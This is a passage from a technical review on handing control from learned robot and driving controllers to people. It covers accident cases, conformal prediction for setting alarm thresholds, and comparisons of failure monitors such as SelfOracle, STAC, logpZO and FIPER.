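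Rarity is another cause, because training on an average gives a network little reason to handle rare events well, and people have had little practice with them either. Strauch describes a pipeline rupture in Michigan in 2010 that set off alarms in the control room almost immediately. For more than 17 hours, the operators mistook the alarms for signs of a "column separation", a break in the flow that changes in terrain can cause. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out through the rupture, and the supervisors they called in accepted the wrong diagnosis. Their simulator training had become routine and had not prepared them for this event. The case involves no learned controller, but it shows that trained people can badly mishandle an event they rarely see.

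Situations that are rare for a controller are not always hard for a person, though. Endsley argues that machine learning is far less capable than people in novel situations. A driver who has never seen an overturned trailer still knows not to drive into it. Rare situations are more likely to be hard for both the controller and the person when everyday knowledge helps little, as in diagnosing a fault inside a pipeline.

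### Faults that the automation hides

Automation can also turn an easy situation into a hard one by camouflaging a growing fault, as Bainbridge warned. Suppose a disturbance d grows steadily, and the controller can apply a correction of at most u_max. The error that the operator sees is roughly

error = max(0, d − u_max)

If d grows by one unit a second and u_max is 20, the operator sees nothing wrong for 20 seconds. The error then starts to grow, and the controller has no correction left to apply. A person who takes over at that moment has to supply the full correction immediately and also find a further remedy.

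The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes an accident that followed this pattern. A flight from Taipei to Los Angeles was cruising at 41,000 feet when its outer right engine lost thrust. The uneven thrust pushed the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings roughly level by turning the control wheel 6 to 10 degrees to the left. As the aircraft slowed, it needed more correction, and the wheel eventually reached 22.9 degrees. The correction also increased drag, which slowed the aircraft further.

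For almost three minutes the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The wheel was the one clear sign of trouble in the cockpit, but the captain did not have his hands on it and was watching the airspeed. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, 3 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine trouble began, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It fell to 9,500 feet before he regained control, and two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries. The captain's statement and the flight recorder data in the NTSB report indicate that he disconnected the autopilot, although Strauch writes that it disengaged itself.

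The NTSB blamed the captain's distraction and his reliance on an autopilot that "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". According to his training manual, pilots should correct with the rudder and disengage the autopilot after losing an engine. On two recent flights of the same aircraft, crews had dealt with similar trouble in the same engine and continued to their destinations. The fault was therefore manageable when a crew dealt with it early, and this handover was so difficult mostly because of the delay.

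Bainbridge proposed that automation monitor process variables for unusual movements as well as control them. In the numerical example, an alarm at a correction of 10 units would sound ten seconds before the controller ran out of margin. The accident involved a conventional autopilot, but a network trained to keep a car in its lane could hide a slowly deflating tyre in much the same way.

### How far machine and human difficulty agree

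Researchers have compared machine and human difficulty mostly by testing how well machines and people identify objects in photographs. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) sorted images into seven levels according to how well people recognised them. Neural networks also became less accurate from level to level, so they shared some of the difficulty. Their accuracy fell more slowly than people's, and nearly all outperformed people on the hardest images. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the sorting ensures that people score 100% at the first level and 0% at the last.

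For handovers, we need the reverse comparison, starting with what the machine finds hard. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) ranked images by a classifier's confidence and by the agreement among several classifiers. People's accuracy was only mildly correlated with either ranking. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) found no significant correlation between the mistakes of people and networks under most kinds of image manipulation, although mildly distorted images produced too few mistakes for a reliable comparison.

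In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) compared the errors people and models made on images distorted by blur, noise, reduced contrast and other changes, with 65 combinations of type and strength. They measured whether two observers, human or model, misidentified the same images, discounting the overlap expected by chance from their accuracy. People agreed with one another more than with almost any model, though some images misled people and models into the same wrong answer. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently similar to people. Convolutional networks, an older type, agreed with people about as well as those models did under moderate distortion, but their agreement fell almost to zero under severe blur or noise.

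A selection effect can occur even when agreement between people and models on individual images is near zero. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both generally became less accurate as the distortions grew stronger. A controller that hands over more often in fog will therefore give people more situations in which they also see poorly, even if the particular scenes that confuse it would not confuse them. But recognising a photograph is very different from controlling a vehicle or a plant, so these experiments cannot be used to estimate the covariance for any real controller.

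Crash records also suggest that automated systems and people have trouble in different situations. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The chance of a crash was lower with automated driving in most similar scenarios, but 5.25 times higher at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times higher when turning. The data cover crashes rather than handovers, and they predate current systems.

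Learned controllers also fail at tasks that people find trivial. In Chakraborty and Bansal's study, a simulated aircraft left the runway because its network mistook a side marking for the centreline, an error that a pilot looking out of the window would easily correct. Handovers of this kind reduce the covariance and lower the person's failure rate, provided that the controller signals for help early enough for the person to make the correction.

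Learned controllers' failures are also harder to foresee. Endsley notes that people can often compensate for unreliable automation by paying more attention when it is likely to have difficulty. Drivers who judge this by what they themselves find difficult will watch closely in fog and relax on a clear, dry road, where a network may still misread a marking.

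## What conformal prediction guarantees about alarms

People who cannot foresee a learned controller's failures need a monitor to warn them, and the monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Most monitors for robot policies set it with conformal prediction, according to *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026). This method uses past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit, without assuming a particular probability distribution. If engineers chose the threshold by trial and error, they would not know how often to expect wrong alarms. Jang and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the safety margin when approving industrial controllers.

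### From past runs to a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives each rollout a single score, such as the highest novelty it detected during the run. Engineers score n successful rollouts that they did not use to build the monitor. They want a threshold that a new successful rollout will exceed with probability at most α.

The argument assumes that the n past rollouts and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but runs with a gripper that gradually wears out are not, because the later scores tend to differ from the earlier ones. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. Split conformal prediction keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data.

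If no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, write the consequence as

P(new score ≤ kth smallest past score) = k / (n + 1)

The engineers need this probability to be at least 1 − α, so they choose

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor raises an alarm if the new score is above the kth smallest past score. Its false-alarm rate is then 1 − k/(n + 1), which is at most α. Ties between scores can only lower it.

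With 50 successful rollouts and α = 0.1, the formula gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score. A new successful rollout exceeds it with probability 5/51, or 9.8%. Although 90% of the past scores are no higher than the 45th, using that score as the threshold would give a false-alarm rate of 6/51, or 11.8%, which is above the 10% target.

For α = 0.01, the formula gives 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, which rounds up to 51, but 50 rollouts provide only 50 scores. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is then infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A finite threshold requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, or at least 99 rollouts for α = 0.01. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score, so one unusual rollout can determine it.

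Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the guarantee holds for any score, even with a poor model and a small sample. They call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because with a bad score the results can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless.

### False alarms and misses require different data

Calibrating on successful rollouts bounds false alarms but gives no information about missed failures. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies the bound but misses every failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present FIPER, a monitor that learns only from successes, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. They say that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

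Engineers bound the miss rate by applying the rank argument to failed runs. Suppose they have 19 failures and set the monitor to raise an alarm at or above the lowest of their scores. A new failure has one chance in 20 of scoring lower than all 19, so the miss rate is 5%. The minimum number of cases is the same as for false alarms, but failures take much longer to collect.

| Limit on the error rate | Calibration cases needed | Runs needed to see that many failures, if one run in 1,000 fails |
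|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9,000 |
| 5% | 19 | 19,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 99,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 999,000 |

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed this approach for robots and driver warnings. In practice, they suggest using about 1.5 times the minimum number of failures, or about 30 for a 5% miss limit. They also prove that a warning system that uses only the ordering of scores and has m failures to learn from must have a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (m + 1)ε to meet a miss limit of ε. With nine failures and a 5% miss limit, the system must raise an alarm in at least half of all safe situations.

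Their driver-warning system predicted where nearby vehicles would go and warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. On recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, 50 to 70 unsafe examples were enough to keep misses within the bound, and the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%. The trade-off was worse on simulated robot grasps, where a 5% limit on missed failures led to false alarms on 11% of good grasps, and a 10% limit led to false alarms on 4%.

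Luo and colleagues then replaced the grasp score with random numbers. Misses stayed within the bound, but the system raised an alarm on 90% to 95% of good grasps, because an uninformative monitor can catch 95% of failures only by sounding almost all the time.

All these tests drew their calibration and test cases at random from the same pool of data, with a new split for each trial, so the two sets were exchangeable by construction. The results therefore show how informative the scores were, but cannot show whether the bound holds when conditions change.

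Feldman and colleagues used human judgement to define failure. A person watches a drone's runs and stops any that become unsafe. The system stores the drone's state at each stop, then raises an alarm whenever a new state is close enough to a stored one. With 25 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or 3.8%. A late alarm still counts as a detection, so the bound does not guarantee any lead time.

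### Thresholds for a whole run

Most monitors compute a score at every step, and a single high score triggers an alarm. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 63% of successful runs would contain at least one. Using the highest score in each run avoids this problem, because each run then counts as one case and the bound covers all its steps together.

A constant threshold works poorly when scores normally rise during a task. If the scores of good runs start near 2, end near 8, and deviate from this trend by up to 2, the threshold has to be about 10. A score of 7 at the start then triggers no alarm, although it is far above normal.

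Römer and colleagues describe a threshold band that follows the normal course instead. Engineers divide the successful runs into two groups and use one group to compute the average score μ(t) at each time t. For each run i in the other group, they find the largest departure from this average:

Rᵢ = max over t of |scoreᵢ(t) − μ(t)| / s(t)

Here s(t) is a scale that can make the band wider at some times than at others. The rank argument then gives a limit R* for these departures, and the threshold at time t is

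μ(t) + R* × s(t)

Each run again contributes one number, so the bound applies to the run as a whole. However, dividing the runs leaves less data for setting the threshold. With 25 runs in each group, the lowest available false-alarm limit is 3.8%, compared with 2.0% when all 50 runs are used to set a constant threshold.

A simpler method calculates a separate threshold for each time step. Römer and colleagues point out that their guarantee does not cover this method, because a good run has another chance of triggering a false alarm at every step. *SAFECAST* (2026) uses a band calibrated over complete runs for vision-language-action policies, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

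### What the averages conceal

The false-alarm rate of 9.8% in the example is an average over all the sets of 50 rollouts the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and its scores may be unusually low. Feldman and colleagues note that, for independent continuous scores, the rate achieved with a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution. In the example, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10% for 43% of calibration sets and exceeds 15% for 11%.

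If engineers set the alarm at the lowest score among 19 failures, the miss rate averages 5%, but it is higher than 5% for 38% of the sets of 19 they might collect. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%, they need 59 failures, with the alarm still set at the lowest score.

The bound also averages over situations. If a fifth of runs are wet, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate may raise false alarms on 1% of dry runs and 21% of wet ones. A monitor with a 10% miss rate may catch every common failure and miss every instance of a type that makes up a tenth of all failures. Luo and colleagues suggest that a driver-warning system would be more useful if its 95% guarantee held whether or not it was raining.

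Engineers can calibrate separately for each kind of weather if they have enough failures from each. With five kinds of weather and a 5% miss limit, they need at least 95 failures, 19 in each kind of weather. Dividing the cases further still doesn't give a useful guarantee for every individual camera image. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat such a guarantee as impossible for inputs that vary continuously, unless further assumptions are made.

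*Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) compared two conformal safety margins for robot navigation, one with a single setting for all surroundings and one that a network adjusted to the context. In simulations with faulty sensing, the adjustable margin raised the success rate from 87.8% to 91.5% and lengthened routes by 4.5%, compared with 12.2% for the fixed margin. It did so with the same amount of caution, but its formal guarantee still holds only on average.

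Misses can also cluster. The bound limits the chance of a miss in each dangerous situation, but one miss can still make another more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together.

Finally, neither bound tells an operator how likely it is that a given alarm is real. This also depends on how often the controller fails. If r is the failure rate, d the share of failures detected and f the false-alarm rate, then

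P(failure, given an alarm) = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

If one run in 1,000 fails and the monitor detects 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about one alarm in 57 is real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, and guaranteeing that rate would take more than 1,100 successful rollouts. If one run in ten failed, two-thirds of alarms would be real at the original detection and false-alarm rates.

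### When conditions change

Learned controllers often fail because their surroundings have changed, and the same change can break exchangeability. The bound may therefore no longer hold when people most need the alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which calibrates a monitor for a two-armed robot on normal runs, acknowledges that the guarantee does not strictly hold in use, because successive measurements are correlated, hardware wears, sensors drift, and operators and surroundings change.

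How serious this is depends on which error the bound covers. Suppose fog raises the scores of runs that still succeed, and half of them now trigger an alarm instead of 10%. The false-alarm bound has failed, but the operators can see that something has changed, and fog may be a good reason for caution. A bound on misses, however, can fail without any sign. If engineers calibrate a monitor on 50 dropped objects, they can't tell from those cases how it will score a collision with a glass door. A monitor calibrated on successes may catch the collision if the glass makes the scene look unfamiliar, but it has no bound on misses.

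Luo and colleagues reply that engineers can collect a new calibration set when conditions shift, since about 50 unsafe examples were enough in most of their experiments. This is reasonable for a simulator or a robot that fails often. But if a system fails once in 1,000 runs, collecting 50 failures takes about 50,000 runs, and the old bound does not apply in the meantime.

Luo and colleagues' threshold depends only on the failed cases, so its bound on misses still holds if the same kinds of failure become rarer or more common. They could therefore deliberately include extra failures in the calibration set.

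### Runs that the controller or the alarm alters

Engineers can break exchangeability by updating the controller. The old calibration scores came from runs of the old network, and the new network may encounter different situations even if it is better on average. The people around the machine may also respond differently. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian and a self-driving car. The car's plan depends on how uncertain the pedestrian's path is, but the pedestrian also reacts to the car, so records of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car do not represent what they will do if it accelerates.

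Alarms can also change runs. A monitor has no direct effect on the machine until its first alarm, so a bound on the first alarm can still hold as long as people behave as they did during calibration. But drivers who trust an alarm may watch the road less than they did during calibration. Luo and colleagues define danger by what would happen without a warning, and leave the effect of warnings on behaviour to future research.

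When an operator interrupts a run, its outcome stays unknown, which can bias later calibration. Suppose a monitor interrupts 10% of good runs, and the engineers recalibrate only on the good runs that were not interrupted. This discards the highest scores, so the new threshold is lower and the false-alarm rate rises to 19%, then to 27% after another round. Where it is safe, letting some flagged runs continue would prevent this.

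### Corrections and what they assume

Statisticians have several ways to restore a guarantee after conditions change, each with its own assumptions. One is to reweight the calibration cases. Each case x counts in proportion to

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common its conditions have become. If rain fell in 10% of calibration runs and now falls in 50%, each rainy run counts five times and each dry run 0.56 times. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, explain that this works only if the same inputs still lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Engineers must also know the ratio or estimate it very accurately. That is plausible for rainfall but much harder for camera images, and no weight can make up for conditions that are missing from the calibration set.

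Robust versions of conformal prediction lower the error limit to allow for any change in the data distribution up to a chosen size. For example, if no event's probability changes by more than five percentage points, engineers can keep the false alarm rate to at most 10% by calibrating for 5%. They must choose the size of the change without data from the new conditions. The guarantee can fail if the actual change is larger, but allowing for too large a change means the monitor rarely raises an alarm.

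Gibbs and Candès instead adjust the setting after each outcome. In their adaptive conformal inference, α is the target error rate and αₜ is the value that the monitor uses at step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Consider a monitor that aims for false alarms on 10% of good runs, with γ = 0.005, the value used in their experiments. A false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which raises the threshold, and a good run without an alarm increases αₜ by 0.0005. The adjustments balance when one good run in ten triggers a false alarm. After T steps, the average error rate satisfies

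|average error − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock price volatility. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive setting stayed near its target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting did not.

The guarantee is slow to take effect, though. With the values above and α₁ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 steps to ensure that the average is within one percentage point of the target. If the error is a missed failure, only failed runs count as steps, and at one failure in 1,000 runs, 18,100 failures would take about 18 million runs. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the requirement to 1,900 failures, but the threshold would swing more widely.

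The method also requires the outcome of every case it learns from, which is often impossible to determine after an operator has taken over. A long-run average also allows errors to cluster. If αₜ falls below zero, the false-alarm monitor in the example has an infinite threshold and raises no alarms until αₜ recovers, even if the controller is failing.

Part of this instability is unavoidable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, study rules that keep the average error over T steps within κT^(−β) of the target for every possible sequence. When conditions are stable and β is at most 1/2, the best such rule departs from the ideal threshold on the order of √T times, the same order as ordinary split conformal prediction. When β is above 1/2, the number of departures grows as T^β.

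Even a perfect threshold produces errors at random. With a 10% error rate over 10,000 runs, the number of errors typically differs from 1,000 by about 30. A rule that keeps the count closer to 1,000 has to override a threshold that was already right. Gui and colleagues therefore use ordinary split conformal prediction and intervene only when the long-run limit requires it. This makes the threshold steadier in stable conditions, but the rule still requires the outcome after each step.

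Other work aims to adapt faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods without needing to know the size of the shift, if the distribution of scores is smooth enough. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises how it uses past data as new data arrive, but its guarantee is still about the long-run average. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* applies the adaptive threshold to a robot and also uses the outcome of each run to update the failure score.

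Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calculate how much a planned change to the controller could affect other people's movements. They bound the shift in a pedestrian's path by a constant times the size of the change in the car's control inputs, then add that bound to the safety margin. If changing the car's acceleration by 1 m/s² can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 50 cm, a change of 0.4 m/s² adds 20 cm to the margin. After each update, they use new runs to check whether the margin can shrink again.

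This guarantee applies to each round of updates rather than to a long-run average. It assumes that the first policy is already safe, and that small changes in driving cause only proportionately small changes in behaviour, with a known limit. The second assumption is doubtful for pedestrians, because a slight difference in a car's speed may determine whether they wait or step out. For a 10% limit with 95% confidence, the method's formula requires about 150 runs after every update. The tests covered a car and a pedestrian in two dimensions, and a drone.

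Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, address a different weakness of the adaptive method, which responds equally to a near miss and a catastrophe. They replace errₜ with

Lₜ = errₜ × (1 + βcₜ)

where cₜ is the cost of breaking a safety limit, scaled from 0 to 1, and β here sets how much severity matters. With α = 0.1 and β = 4, a prediction error that breaks no limit shifts the setting by 0.9γ, while one that leads to the worst possible violation shifts it by 4.9γ. The controller then becomes more cautious much faster after a serious violation.

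Wu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the long-run frequency of violations and their average severity. The proof needs no model of the machine, but it assumes that prediction errors have a maximum size and that engineers can measure how far each state is from the safety limit and how severe a violation is. Because the bounds allow some violations, they suit a plant that can drift out of range and recover, but they offer little protection to a car whose first violation is a crash.

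## Tests of monitors built without examples of failure

Conformal prediction can limit how often a monitor raises false alarms, but how many failures the monitor catches depends on the score it uses. Failures are dangerous or expensive to collect, and Römer and colleagues note that they are too varied for labelled examples to cover. Many researchers therefore build the score from successful runs or the controller's training data, and treat a departure from the normal pattern as a sign of trouble. The departure may be in the controller's observations or in its planned actions.

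### What each score responds to

A monitor should respond mainly to epistemic uncertainty, which comes from too little relevant training data and can be reduced with more. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) gives the example of a network trained only on highways that receives an image of a dirt track. The network will still output a steering angle, but its epistemic uncertainty should be high. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world. For example, a driver at a fork may go left or right, and more recordings of the fork won't settle which. This randomness is a less useful warning sign because it is present in successful runs too.

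An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among several copies of a network, each trained on the same data from different random starting values. The copies tend to agree where data are plentiful and can differ more elsewhere, so the variance of their outputs can serve as a score. Dropout approximates an ensemble with only one network. It switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training, to stop the network from fitting its examples too closely. If engineers leave dropout on while the car drives and pass each image through the network many times, the outputs vary, and their spread is the score.

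The spread can still include randomness in the world. For networks that choose among intervals of steering angle, Michelmore and colleagues isolate the epistemic part with a quantity called mutual information:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Here H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if one option is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Suppose the average prediction is 50% left and 50% right, so its entropy is 0.69. If the passes through the network agree, each giving 50/50, each prediction also has an entropy of 0.69, and the mutual information is zero. If the passes disagree, half giving 99% left and half 99% right, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, and the mutual information is 0.64.

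An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on normal driving, it rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error, which is the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, measures how unfamiliar an image is. This calculation does not involve the controller, so the error can rise for an unfamiliar image that has no effect on the steering.

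Random network distillation also measures unfamiliarity, using two networks. The target network has random parameters that never change. Engineers train the predictor network to reproduce the target's outputs on data from successful runs. Because the predictor has learned to match the target only on familiar inputs, the gap between their outputs tends to widen on unfamiliar ones.

Consistency scores apply to controllers that plan several actions at a time. Each new plan overlaps with the end of the previous one, and a large change in the overlapping part suggests erratic behaviour. Even an entirely new scene does not raise the score if the plans stay steady.

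### From SelfOracle to ensembles

Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, built an early monitor called SelfOracle from an autoencoder. They tested it on three networks that steer from camera images, in 72 simulations with changing daylight, rain, snow and fog. With a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, the best version predicted 77% of crashes and departures from the road. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of three-second stretches of ordinary driving. In the altered conditions, it raised them in 11.9% of safe stretches, and seven in ten alarms were false. The paper's introduction reports the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but with the threshold set for 1%, the monitor predicted only 56%.

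SelfOracle predicted failures nearly as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. The researchers warn that the test may partly explain this, because the simulated weather changed gradually and gave signs of trouble long before the car left the road.

In the same simulator, Michelmore and colleagues estimated uncertainty by running each image through the network 128 times with dropout. Mutual information measured three seconds beforehand identified 73% of crashes, with a false-alarm rate of 28%. They also tested whether uncertainty could reveal unsafe steering angles, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Mutual information scored 0.77, compared with 0.64 for plain variance from a similar network that output the angle as a continuous number.

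Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, connected such a score to a handover. Their controller had a probability distribution over its parameters, and the monitor measured the share of sampled versions that chose nearly the same steering angle as the controller. If fewer than 70% did, the car slowed down and alerted the operator. If fewer than 60% did, it braked and asked the operator to take over. In unfamiliar conditions with an obstacle ahead, the monitor raised the share of safe runs from 0% to 90%. In the familiar scene, the car drove safely without asking for help. However, the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing uncertainty rise as the car approached an obstacle, so the result does not show how the monitor would handle a hazard nobody had studied.

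Ensembles later outperformed both dropout and the SelfOracle autoencoder. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared the methods on 265 simulated failures, with each method at its best threshold. On average across warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, an ensemble of ten networks caught 96% of failures, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Dropout caught 92% of failures, but only 37% of its alarms were correct. SelfOracle caught 79%, and 60% of its alarms were correct.

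The gap between SelfOracle and the ensemble was widest when faulty controllers failed in ordinary sunshine. SelfOracle caught 57% of those failures and the ensemble caught 95%. A likely reason is that the images still looked much like the autoencoder's training data.

An ensemble of five networks took only 2.5 milliseconds per image, but each network was smaller than 5 megabytes. Running several copies of a large robot policy takes far more computing power. Researchers who monitor such policies have mostly turned to scores that need only one copy.

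### Comparing successive plans

Many recent robot policies are generative, meaning that they turn random noise into a sequence of actions. The same camera image can therefore lead to different plans, each of them reasonable. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, developed a consistency score for these policies called STAC. If a policy plans h actions and carries out k of them before planning again, consecutive plans overlap for h − k actions. STAC samples a batch of plans each time, measures the distance D between the old and new distributions of the overlapping actions, and adds up the distances:

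score after j replans = D(plans₀, plans₁) + D(plans₁, plans₂) + … + D(plansⱼ₋₁, plansⱼ)

Comparing whole distributions prevents false alarms when the routes to the left and right of an obstacle remain equally likely, but the policy samples one at one step and the other at the next.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots closed a box. When the researchers changed the box's dimensions, the policy succeeded in only 41% of runs. STAC caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms on 7% of the successes. Three monitors that measured how closely images resembled those from successful runs flagged every run, including the successes.

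Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found STAC much less practical. In nearly all of their simulated settings, its alarms came later than the average finishing time of successful runs. It also needed 1.45 seconds per step to sample and compare 256 plans. Römer and colleagues attribute much of the delay to the running total. Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals eventually pass the threshold mainly because they have had more time to grow.

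### Learning what successful runs look like

Xu and colleagues' framework, FAIL-Detect, combines a score with a threshold that varies over the course of a task. They compared nine scores, including their own, logpZO, which uses a network trained to transform observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The score is the squared distance from the centre of that distribution, since unfamiliar observations end up further out than familiar ones. Computing logpZO took about 0.04 seconds per step.

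The tests covered four simulated manipulation tasks and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left without an alarm. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm gets 50%. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best.

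Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Such a score might miss a problem visible only in those images.

### How FIPER combines two scores

FIPER, the monitor developed by Römer and colleagues, checks both what the policy senses and what it plans. It begins with the policy's encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images and other measurements into the internal representation from which the policy generates actions. Random network distillation gives a novelty score for this representation z:

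novelty = ‖predictor(z) − target(z)‖

Using the internal representation directs the score towards changes that could affect the actions, instead of every visible change.

FIPER then samples a batch of planned action sequences. For each future step, it sorts the sampled positions into bins along each axis and computes their entropy, then adds the results over the sequence. Entropy is more informative than variance here, as an example with ten numbered bins across the robot's path shows. If the robot has two clear routes around an obstacle, with half the plans in bin 1 and half in bin 10, the variance is 20.25 and the entropy is 0.69. If there is no clear route and the plans are spread evenly over all ten bins, the variance falls to 8.25 but the entropy rises to 2.30. High entropy can still be harmless, for example where the human demonstrators were inconsistent.

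Next, FIPER sums each score over a sliding window of recent steps, so that a brief anomaly has less effect. In a comparison, monitors that used only the latest step flagged most successful runs. Each sum has its own threshold, calibrated on successful runs, and FIPER raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds.

The researchers tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. The simulated robots sorted blocks by colour, stacked blocks, and pushed a T-shaped object into position. The real robots folded a rope into a pretzel shape and pushed a chair. To induce failures, they changed, for example, the sizes of the blocks and the initial position of the chair. The researchers calibrated the monitors on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one.

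The table gives balanced accuracy first, then detection time as a percentage of the task's maximum length. A dash replaces the detection time where a monitor caught fewer than 40% of failures or flagged more than 60% of successes.

| Task | FIPER | logpZO | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 66%, 32% | 67%, 48% | 48%, – |
| Stacking blocks | 73%, 28% | 69%, 49% | 66%, – |
| Pushing a T-shape | 71%, 32% | 55%, – | 71%, 52% |
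| Folding a rope | 85%, 33% | 65%, 24% | 67%, 44% |
| Pushing a chair | 96%, 27% | 92%, 26% | 88%, 30% |
| Average | 78%, 30% | 69%, 35% | 68%, 42% |

FIPER was the most accurate on average, but logpZO was slightly better on the sorting task and STAC matched FIPER on the T-shape task. The researchers chose each method's window size and threshold type based on its results on these same tasks, so accuracy on a new task could be lower.

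Detection time is measured from the start of the run, and only for failures that the monitor caught. An alarm at 30% of the maximum run length could come long before the failure or after the robot has dropped the object. A later audit of FIPER examined whether alarms came before or after the failure.

### Harmless novelty and confident mistakes

Monitors built only from examples of success make two persistent errors. They raise alarms in unfamiliar situations that the controller can handle, and they raise none when the controller is confidently wrong.

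False alarms were a severe problem in Xu and colleagues' robot tests. When the towel was crumpled or had a new colour, some scores flagged nearly every run if their thresholds had been set using runs from familiar conditions. The policy sometimes completed the task, though often slowly or jerkily, and the researchers suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. Setting the thresholds using successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers can do this only after they know what those conditions are.

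FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, which is meant to reduce these false alarms. Römer and colleagues compared it with a version that raises an alarm when either score is high.

| Alarm rule | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Separate for each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
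| Either score high | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high | Band for the whole run | 98% | 82% | 8% |

When band thresholds were used throughout, requiring both scores to cross their thresholds before raising an alarm cut false alarms from 82% to 16% of successful runs. It also reduced the share of failures caught from 98% to 72% and delayed the alarms. FIPER's main results come from the top row, whose thresholds the conformal guarantee does not cover. If one run in 100 failed and the rates in that row held, about one alarm in 39 would be real. The tests deliberately included many unfamiliar conditions, so the false-alarm rate could be lower in routine work.

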